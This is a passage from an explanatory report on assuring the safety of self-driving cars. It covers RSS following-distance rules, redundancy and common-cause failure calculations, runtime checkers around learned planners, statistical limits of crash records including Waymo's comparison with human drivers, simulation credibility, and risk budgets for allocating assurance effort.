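Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 31 m/s, and another 120.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

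If the gap falls below this minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". After the response time, the car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows these rules never hits the car in front, provided the braking assumptions hold and the front car does not reverse. The car can apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation simple in dense traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

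None of these proofs covers the measurements that go into the formula. Suppose perception puts the front car's speed at 30 m/s when it is really 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, the front car can stop in 39.1 metres, so the minimum gap is about 96 metres. A checker with the wrong speed would accept 79 metres, which is 17 metres too short. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, and the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule permits, the rear car hits the stopped car at about 42 km/h, even though it followed RSS for the speed it measured.

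The choice of parameters matters too. Drivers who leave the commonly recommended two-second gap would be only 60 metres behind at this speed, and an RSS checker with these values would classify that distance as unsafe. If the checker assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum would rise to 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. In a later post, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) say that companies should be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

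Even with perfect measurements, RSS can't prevent every crash. A car surrounded by traffic can't always stop other cars from hitting it. RSS is meant to ensure only that the car doesn't cause a crash. Mobileye therefore sets a target of zero crashes caused by driving decisions. That leaves perception errors, which Mobileye treats separately, relying on redundancy.

### The primary, guardian and fallback calculation

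Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state a theorem about Mobileye's combination of a primary system, a guardian that checks its answer, and a fallback. If each fails with probability at most e, independently of the others, the combination fails with a probability of order e². The exact figure comes from adding up the ways it can go wrong:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability e²;
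- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability e²(1 − e);
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability e²(1 − e).

The total is 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small. If e is 1 in 1,000, the combination fails about 3 times in a million, so it is more than 300 times as reliable as one system alone.

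Common-cause failures remove most of this advantage. Suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as dense fog or the same labelling mistake in their training data. All three then fail together in 1 case in 10,000. The remaining, independent failures add only 3 × (0.0009)², or 2.4 in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 10,000, which makes three systems only about ten times as reliable as one.

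If a tenth of failures still share a cause, halving each system's failure rate roughly halves the rate of joint failures. The part due to independent failures falls to a quarter, but the much larger part due to common causes falls only to a half. To bring the common-cause part down to 3 in a million, engineers would have to cut the share of failures with a common cause to 0.3% or less. To show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that they had reached that rate, they would need about a million separate situations without a joint failure.

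*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models how such designs fail over time in a driverless motorway system. It assumes that each complex part fails once in 100,000 hours and that 12.5% of those failures are common-cause. Of the four architectures compared, the safest over 35,000 hours had separate checkers for the main system and the fallback. A design with one checker for both was less safe and stayed in service for less time, because it begins an emergency manoeuvre after any single failure.

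Drago and colleagues found that changing the common-cause share had almost no effect on the chance that a system would eventually end in a safe stop. This need not contradict the calculation above, because they modelled permanent failures that nobody repairs. Every system in their model eventually breaks, so the outcome depends mainly on how it responds. A misread scene, by contrast, may last only a second, and the outcome then depends on whether all the systems misread it at the same time. The study's failure rates were assumed rather than measured, so its comparison between designs is more useful than any absolute figure.

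### Tests around learned planners

Three evaluations from October and November 2026 added checks to learned planners in simulation and left the original planners unchanged.

Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, used 3,625 five-second scenes reconstructed from real drives and counted an incident when the car left the road or caused a collision. Their basic safeguards hold a stationary car until the vehicle ahead has moved away, stop the car behind other road users and keep it within the road shown on the planner's own map. They then added a second trajectory generator, trained to stay at least 15 cm inside the road edge, and more rules for when to stop, creep forward or set off.

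*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a planner on simulated routes, many with unusual hazards. A checker uses written rules to score each trajectory for collisions, road boundaries, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. The full system also corrects the checker's list of objects. When every proposed trajectory fails the rules, a vision-language model selects a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, and the checker applies the same rules to it before the car moves.

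Hu and colleagues use an optimiser to generate several alternatives to the planner's trajectory, then discard any that would bring the car within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. Their radar brake acts on the remaining trajectories.

| Layer | Crashes or incidents, without and with the layer | Success or score, without and with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, basic safeguards | 103 and 90 incidents | Mean score 0.936 and 0.924 |
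| Shu and colleagues, full system | 103 and 45 incidents | Mean score 0.936 and 0.957 |
| *AutoAgent0*, written rules only | 0.445 and 0.095 collisions per route | 63.4% and 60.0% of routes |
| *AutoAgent0*, full system | 0.445 and 0.145 collisions per route | 63.4% and 83.4% of routes |
| Hu and colleagues, full system | 117 and 97 collisions on 220 routes | 20.9% and 28.6% of routes |

The written rules in *AutoAgent0* prevented nearly four fifths of collisions, but the basic safeguards of Shu and colleagues prevented only about an eighth of incidents. Most of their later improvement came from the second trajectory generator, which changes what the car plans to do instead of checking it. Hu and colleagues tested their car with and without its check on 36 routes. It drove almost the same distance either way, but had 10 collisions with the check and 17 without it.

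These numbers are encouraging, but the planners were far worse than anything a company could put on the road. The planner that Hu and colleagues used collided about eight times per kilometre. Many of its mistakes were probably easy to catch, and a checker that catches them may do less well against the rare failures of a good planner. Delay is another obstacle, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres each second. Hu and colleagues' planning layer adds about 100 milliseconds to each step, and the recovery decisions in *AutoAgent0* take seconds.

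### Shared perception

A checker that relies on the planner's own perception will miss many of the planner's mistakes. This is why the basic safeguards of Shu and colleagues did so little. In most failures, the planned path crossed the road edge by a few decimetres at a place where the planner's map still showed road. The safeguard checked the path against that same map, so it detected no error. Even with the full system, 38 of the 45 remaining incidents were departures from the road. Hu and colleagues' check has a similar weakness, because it uses the planner's predictions of where other road users will go.

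The obvious answer is to give the checker its own sensing. Correcting the list of detected objects in *AutoAgent0*, partly by comparing camera with LiDAR data, raised success from 60.0% to 74.0% and nearly halved the remaining collisions. The planner used only cameras, so LiDAR gave the checker information the planner lacked. When the simulator supplied perfect information about the scene, the full system's success rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, which suggests that perception still limited it.

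Mobileye's *True Redundancy* takes this further, with one channel using cameras and another using radar and LiDAR. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) gives the usual argument for this design, that two independent channels will rarely fail at the same time. Different sensors make independence more plausible but don't guarantee it, since heavy spray can affect a camera and a LiDAR at once.

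Another option is a channel with no learned components. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main perception path in which several AI models vote, and a simpler fallback path that uses no AI. A routine that groups LiDAR points into solid objects isn't trained, so it can't have learned the same mistake as a network. It should work well for detecting a stopped lorry, but it is much less help with a painted road edge or a police officer's gesture, which engineers need networks to recognise.

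### False interventions

Even an accurate checker can be wrong in most of its interventions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the planner's trajectories is unsafe, and the checker rejects 99% of the unsafe ones and 0.1% of the safe ones. Out of a million trajectories, it rejects 99 unsafe ones and about 1,000 safe ones, so about 91% of its interventions are mistakes. If the car plans ten times a second, that is about 36 false rejections an hour. As the planner improves, unsafe trajectories become rarer and a larger share of the checker's interventions are mistakes.

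Some false rejections have little effect, because the replacement plan is almost the same as the original. Others make the car brake hard in front of a lorry or wait indefinitely at a junction. In an early simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) found that a fallback layer around a learned planner cut collisions by 95% but increased passive driving by 29.5%.

*AutoAgent0* also compares its design with simpler checkers, including one that brakes whenever the car violates an RSS distance. On 160 routes, the planner succeeded on 102 by itself and on 89 with RSS braking. The car drove each route only once, so part of this difference may be chance. But the driving score, which also counts partial progress and penalties, rose from 66.7 to 69.5 with RSS braking.

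The effect of safeguards on the score also depends on which scenes the testers choose. Shu and colleagues' basic safeguards lowered the mean score in their own test because cars that the safeguards held back made less progress than the human driver. On the 1,000 hidden scenes of an official competition, the same safeguards raised the mean score from 0.9205 to 0.9711.

A stricter checker usually also rejects more safe trajectories. Hu and colleagues test each trajectory against the most likely path of every other road user. When they required trajectories to stay clear of every path with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. Adding checkers has a similar effect. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that when any of several checkers can trigger the fallback, each new one adds its own false alarms.

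One remedy for false alarms is to wait until the alarm has lasted for some time. Hu and colleagues' radar brake waits for a few updates, but a wait can be too long, as Uber's one-second delay was in the Tempe crash. A better remedy is to improve the fallback. In the primary, guardian and fallback scheme, a false rejection does harm only if the fallback is also wrong. If the fallback is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a guardian that wrongly rejects 1 in 100 good answers would add only about 1 failure in 100,000. An oversensitive guardian is therefore tolerable if the fallback can drive normally, but much less so if it can only stop.

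### When no safe action is left

By the time a checker rejects a trajectory, every alternative may be unsafe. *The Safety Shell* points out that scenes too hard for the main planner may also be too hard for a simple fallback. In *AutoAgent0*, the car avoided some collisions but ended up standing still because no recovery manoeuvre fitted into the available space.

Engineers can reduce this problem by requiring the car to have a safe way out before it commits to a manoeuvre. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the checker tests whether a manoeuvre has a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every place other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions. Suppose the car plans to change lanes while a vehicle approaches from behind in the other lane. If the fail-safe trajectory overlaps with where that vehicle might be, the checker rejects the lane change while the car is still safely in its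 own lane.

If a later plan fails the check, the car can continue along the last trajectory that passed, then switch to the fail-safe one. As a last resort, it makes an emergency stop. The checker doesn't test the emergency stop, because the car would have no other option if the stop failed the check. The worst-case assumptions can also be wrong. Another vehicle that accelerates harder than they allow may reach a place the checker considered clear.

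Stopping can be dangerous too, because a stationary car can be hit from behind. When Shu and colleagues let their safeguards move a stationary car slowly forward into clear space instead of holding it still, the number of scenes in which a following vehicle ran into it fell by half. The following vehicle replayed a recording and could not react, so the test overstates the danger. Drago and colleagues assume in their main model that a prepared emergency manoeuvre succeeds only 85% of the time. Varying that figure between 75% and 95% most affected the architectures that respond to the first failure by stopping. A company that relies on such a manoeuvre therefore needs evidence that it works, including at full motorway speed and with a vehicle close behind.

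### Learned checkers

The Simplex argument depends on a checker simple enough for engineers to verify, but many checks need perception and prediction from a neural network. Waymo calls its validation layer both AI-based and a "hard backstop". If a network decides whether a trajectory passes, engineers need the same kind of evidence for the checker that they were trying to avoid needing for the learned driver.

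*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds of learned checker: detectors of unfamiliar inputs, networks that predict failures from a model's internal signals, and monitors that check for inconsistent successive actions. The paper's own monitor compares a driving model's trajectory with the model's written description of the intended manoeuvre. This can catch a model that describes slowing down but plans to speed up. If the model misses a pedestrian, though, and both its description and its trajectory have the car carry on, the two agree and the monitor can't detect the error.

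A learned checker still has advantages. Judging one trajectory is often easier than producing a good one, and engineers can train the checker on different data and with a different objective. The 3e² calculation also applies to a learned checker if its failure rate is low and its failures are independent of the others. But engineers have to measure both properties, and repeat the measurements whenever they retrain either network. A learned checker can also introduce new failures, as SMIRK's did when it rejected pedestrians dressed as construction workers.

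A checker's test score also depends on which unsafe trajectories engineers use. A checker might reject 99% of the unsafe trajectories that engineers made by distorting good ones, but only half of those that the planner actually produces. This can happen when the checker and the planner learned from the same recordings and so misjudge the same scenes. To measure how many of the planner's failures the checker catches, engineers have to collect those failures, keep them out of the checker's training data and test the checker on them.

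## How much can driving the whole car prove?

A car's crash record over enough miles covers both its learned and classical parts, the networks, controllers and checkers, as well as everything that passes between them. It also covers faults that nobody thought to test for. Waymo has now driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. But even a large fleet needs many months to show how often its cars kill people, or how safe a new software version is. Until then, engineers have to base their safety argument on what is inside the car and what they have changed.

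### The rule of three

Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. So if a car has driven n miles without such a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that r is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. To show that a car has a lower rate, a company would have to drive it 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles (440 million km) without a death.

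*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, brought the calculation into the debate about self-driving cars. It used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gave a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At today's death rate, a single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two would raise it to 572 million.

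Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, a company has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. If its cars caused deaths at the human rate, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and the company had reached 271 million by the end of June. At that pace, it drives 273 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives them while running a taxi service, so it gets the evidence after releasing the system.

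### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
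| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The first three rows of counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but leave out the largest uncertainty, which is in the human crash rate.

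Waymo builds the human crash rate in four steps. It starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a fleet's record includes each of its vehicles that crashes. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look worse than it is. For injury crashes, Waymo then adjusts for the 32% that federal researchers estimate drivers never report to police. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

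The result does not depend on any one of these choices. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction would disappear only if the estimated human rate were more than five times the true rate. The differences between cities are less reliable. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the gap comes from the difference in human rates, which are 6.71 and 2.49.

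According to Quartz (2026), critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the institute read the reports that driverless-car companies must file with NHTSA and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adding crashes to the human total. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

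Two methods with different weaknesses therefore give almost the same figure for injuries. They are not fully independent, because the mileage and the crash descriptions both came from Waymo. The smaller sample also left some comparisons uncertain, including the one for crashes with cyclists. Waymo's cars had three of these, and the interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to 269% more.

Empty cars may also bias the results, since a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, which answers most of the objection.

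Other differences probably make Waymo look worse in the comparison. The share of its driving done overnight is about four times that of an average driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and the human rate does not account for the greater danger at night. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but a study of insurance claims found that they had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

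The average driver may be too low a standard. The human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a car "safe". The new UN rules use a competent and careful driver as the standard, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. The comparison with average drivers also excludes freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

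### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate is a poor comparison because it counts people killed on all roads, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets.

Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. In the areas they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had been in no more than one.

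Waymo reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. That is fewer than the six expected at the average driver's rate, but a car no safer than the average driver would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The total could also rise, because Waymo leaves out a crash until it has the police report.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average driver. That estimate is now out of date because the fleet has grown, and the drop in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also in fewer fatal crashes. But his main point still holds, because the published figures don't yet show a reduction in fatal crashes.

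Even a conclusive driving record might not settle whether a company should have been allowed to put its cars on the road. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets out the objection that a drug company can't avoid the rules for clinical trials by arguing that patients would have died anyway. Waymo, however, uses its safety case to decide whether to release software, and uses its crash statistics afterwards to check that the process worked.

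### Miles with a human supervisor

A crash in a supervised car usually requires two failures: the system makes a dangerous mistake and the driver doesn't correct it in time. Roughly,

crash rate = rate of dangerous mistakes × share that the driver misses

Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver misses 1 in 100 of them, so the car crashes once in a million miles. An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver comes to trust the system and misses 1 in 10. The car still crashes once in a million miles, so its crash record with a supervising driver doesn't show that the updated system would be ten times safer than the old one without a driver.

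This is why the mileage of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which customers supervise, is weak evidence of how the software would drive alone. Drivers also choose when to use it and can switch it off before a difficult junction, so its miles may be easier than average. Crash counts without mileage are weak evidence too. Tesla accounts for most US crash reports involving Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

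A company can try to remove the driver's contribution by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, and counted simulated collisions alongside real ones. Those miles were enough to detect moderate or large changes in the rate of minor collisions, but not of severe ones. The method would be harder to apply to Tesla's customers, who may take over because they are impatient or have changed their minds about the route. It also requires the company to show that its simulator is accurate.

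Results from supervised driving can be misleading even when the supervisors are professional drivers. In San Francisco, self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Without safety drivers, Cruise's cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service, but outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for it. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

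*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage. If single-vehicle crashes made up half of a company's total but a tenth of human drivers' crashes, the company would know where its cars were relatively weak, but not whether they crashed more often than people do. The study's data also end in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

### When the city, vehicle or software changes

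The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine several cities and many versions of its software and hardware. Anyone who uses those miles to predict how the next version will drive has to argue that these differences don't matter much.

There is some direct evidence for cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. Its cars were in about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from human drivers, so the benefit appeared there as well. Human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

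Insurers have a standard way to combine a short local record with a longer one from elsewhere, called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless cars, with Waymo's mileage as its example. In the textbook form, the estimate is

Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = n/(n + k)

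Here n is the distance driven in the new conditions and k reflects how similar the old conditions are. If k is 20 million miles, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles give a Z of 0.3. The estimated injury-crash rate is then 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.67, or about 0.71 per million miles. If past rates have varied greatly from city to city, k should be smaller, so that the old record counts for less.

The old record may provide almost no evidence about another company's cars, which is why Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Waymo. It is partly useful for a new vehicle from the same company. The new brakes and steering need their own tests, and if the cameras are in different positions, the networks receive images unlike those from the old car. A company whose system has readable outputs can compare the objects the two vehicles detect on the same streets. If they match, the company can reuse some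 of its evidence about planning.

New software is a harder case because it can change the car's behaviour everywhere at once. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so measuring a new version's rate to within 20% would take about 96 crashes, or 143 million miles. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars would take roughly eight or nine months to drive that far. If Waymo replaces the version sooner, the measurement will never be finished. Some faults wouldn't affect the crash rate at all. For example, one fault made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, but they didn't hit anyone.

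The split between learned and classically engineered parts affects how much of the old driving record still applies after a change. Suppose engineers edit one written rule and find, by replaying old drives, that the edit changes the car's behaviour in only 1 mile in 10,000. Even if the edited rule caused an injury crash in 1 of every 1,000 affected miles, it would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to the existing 0.67. The engineers can then concentrate their tests on the affected miles.

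Retraining a large network usually changes every trajectory at least slightly, so no part of the earlier driving record applies exactly to the new version. Engineers can replay old drives through both versions and measure how much the trajectories differ. A difference under 10 cm in 99.9% of cases is useful evidence, but small differences can build up as the car moves, and the remaining 0.1% may contain most of the danger. The company has to argue statistically that the two versions are similar, whereas the edited rule leaves most of the driving exactly as it was.

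This advantage depends on how well engineers can trace the effects of a change. As with Waymo's school-bus violations, a change to one module can affect more of the car's behaviour than developers expect, particularly when other modules have adapted to that module's mistakes.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Companies have to approve new software before it has driven many road miles, so they rely heavily on simulation. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive and checks what the new software would have done. Waymo considers this insufficient because the other traffic doesn't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. In closed-loop simulation, other road users respond, and each decision the software makes affects what the car faces next.

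A company can also use a closed-loop simulator to estimate crash rates. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles and the software crashes in 1 of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins, those cut-ins cause an estimated one crash per 10 million miles. The simulator can measure how often the software crashes in a cut-in, but the frequency of cut-ins has to come from real roads. If they are actually five times as common, the estimate is a fifth of what it should be, however many simulations the company runs.

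*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware's planner in simulated traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planner crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It was given the true positions of all objects and states of the traffic lights, so the result excludes perception errors. The crashes show that the simulator can expose planning failures. The study presents the crash rate as evidence that the simulator can estimate such rates, but checking the figure would require comparing it with crashes on real roads.

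That comparison is the basic test of a simulator's credibility. Engineers can recreate recorded encounters, run the same software version the car used, and check whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment and leaves the same gap. If the simulator generates sensor data, they can also check whether the detector misses the same people in real and simulated images. They should use encounters that played no part in building the simulator. Most recordings show ordinary driving, so a match is weaker evidence about near-crashes, where the simulator matters most.

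Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that it would prevent many deaths. But the sample includes only crashes that humans had, often because of mistakes that software doesn't make, such as driving drunk. It can't include deaths caused by new kinds of mistakes that the software might make.

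### One model as driver, simulator and critic

In Waymo's development process, a simulator creates situations, the driving software responds, and an AI "Critic" judges the result. According to Waymo, all three come from the same foundation model, a large network that the company adapts to each job. Sharing a model lets improvements in one job help the others, but it also risks common-cause failure, in which a single flaw affects all three.

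Suppose the foundation model has learned that people holding bicycles at the kerb always wait. The simulator will rarely show one stepping into the road, so the driving software gets little training in braking for them. If the software passes them too fast, the Critic may not flag it. A billion more simulated miles would not reveal the mistake, because all three networks share it.

Waymo recognises part of this problem. It describes the Critic as a way to keep the driving software from "grading its own homework", and says it combines the Critic with calibrated driving data and human judgement. Real driving also produces events that the model did not generate. But engineers use the Critic to help choose which of those events to look at, so a blind spot can persist until someone outside notices it. Complaints from riders, police reports and the citations for passing school buses are valuable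 because they don't depend on the model.

Engineers can measure how far the three networks share mistakes. They can plant known faults in the driving software, much as comma inserts errors into its safety code, and count how many the Critic catches. They can also train a second simulator with a different design on different data and look for situations where the two disagree. Waymo has not published results from such tests, so outsiders can't tell how much its tens of billions of simulated miles add to the evidence from the road.

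## Where should assurance effort go, part by part?

A company has limited time and money for tests, reviews and proofs. In a driverless car, learned perception usually deserves the largest share, because it fails more often than the hardware, its failure rate is uncertain, and each retraining can change that rate. The brakes, steering and power supply fail far less often, but the company still needs strong evidence that they are reliable because every fallback depends on them. In driver assistance, much of the effort should go to the driver supervising the system.

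### An illustrative risk budget

Suppose a driverless car in a town has to brake twice an hour for a pedestrian who steps into its path (a "conflict"). In 1 of every 100,000 conflicts, perception fails to detect the pedestrian in time, which makes 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one every 50,000 hours. The brake hardware fails 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the ASIL D limit. These figures are illustrative.

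| Design | Perception failures per hour | Brake failures per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brakes ten times better | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 2.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Perception ten times better | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tenfold better brake lowers the total by less than 0.05%. Engineers would gain as much by preventing 1 in every 2,200 perception failures.

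The same kind of sum can estimate injuries. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For each hazardous situation, they calculate

injury rate = rate of the situation × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

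If the town car hits half of the pedestrians it fails to detect and seriously injures a fifth of those it hits, it causes 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries an hour.

The formula also suggests remedies other than a better detector. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 30 km/h, so slowing down beside parked vehicles may leave it enough room to stop even after a late detection. Werling and colleagues give a similar example, in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. In their simulation, the first design caused about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries an hour in this situation alone, against a target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for all situations together. They warn that their numbers are not realistic. Speed mattered most, and more accurate control would have helped little. They therefore limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic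 in the next lane.

Models differ on whether perception or planning matters more for safety. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) assumes that rules such as RSS can deal with planning errors as long as perception is correct. Using recorded driving on German motorways, it estimates that perception needs an error rate below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average a million hours between failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) largely determines how safe the car is.

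The disagreement comes mostly from the inputs. In some of the intersection experiments, the policy fails in 1 of 1,000 hazards when perception has failed, and in 1 of 100,000 when perception has worked. If perception fails in 1 of 10,000 hazards, then out of 10 million hazards, perception failures lead to 1 accident and the policy's own failures cause about 100. The town budget instead counts every perception failure as dangerous. A company therefore needs to measure how often the car avoids a crash after perception fails. There is no settled figure it can use instead. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts perception's share of the total risk anywhere from a tenth to a half, and calls this an ad hoc assumption.

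### Why the brakes still need strong evidence

The budget's figure of 10⁻⁸ is a claim that engineers have to support. Suppose that early in development they estimate a 1 in 10 chance that both braking channels share a power connector, which would raise the failure rate to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁵, half the rate for perception. They might rule out the problem in a few days by tracing the wiring and cutting each supply in turn, and few improvements to a detector would remove as much expected risk with so little work.

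A brake failure also defeats the other safeguards. In a simplified version of BMW's design, separate camera, radar and LiDAR channels each check for an obstacle, and the car brakes if at least two request braking. Werling and colleagues show how this design reduces the testing needed. If the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support that figure by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

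This hundredfold reduction assumes that the channels fail independently, and it applies only to detection. All three channels send their requests through one voter to one braking system. If the computer delays the command, the car brakes late, however many sensors detected the pedestrian. Likewise, a steering fault can prevent the car from pulling over when the fallback requires it.

### Ranking the parts of a driverless car

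A low estimated failure rate is therefore not enough reason to neglect a part. Four other properties matter:

- authority over motion, meaning how directly a fault in the part can make the car move dangerously;
- uncertainty about performance, meaning how far the true failure rate could be from the estimate;
- dependence of other parts, meaning how much else stops working if this part fails, including fallbacks;
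- frequency of change, meaning how soon the evidence goes out of date.

Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update may invalidate earlier driving experience, whereas evidence about a brake valve can stay valid for years.

The table applies these criteria to a driverless car with learned perception, a learned planner and a hand-written checker. The ratings are judgements, and a different design would need different ones.

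| Part | Authority | Uncertainty | Dependence | Change | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Low | Medium | High | Low | Tests in rain, glare and dirt, and with each sensor blocked |
| Learned perception | Medium | High | High | High | Dangerous misses, and how long they last, in encounters with people absent from the training data |
| Tracking and thresholds | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Code review, and replays with changing labels and gaps in detection |
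| Learned planner | High | High | Medium | High | Closed-loop tests that compare each version with the last |
| Runtime checker | High | Medium | High | Low | The share of the planner's real failures that it catches, and its rate of false rejections |
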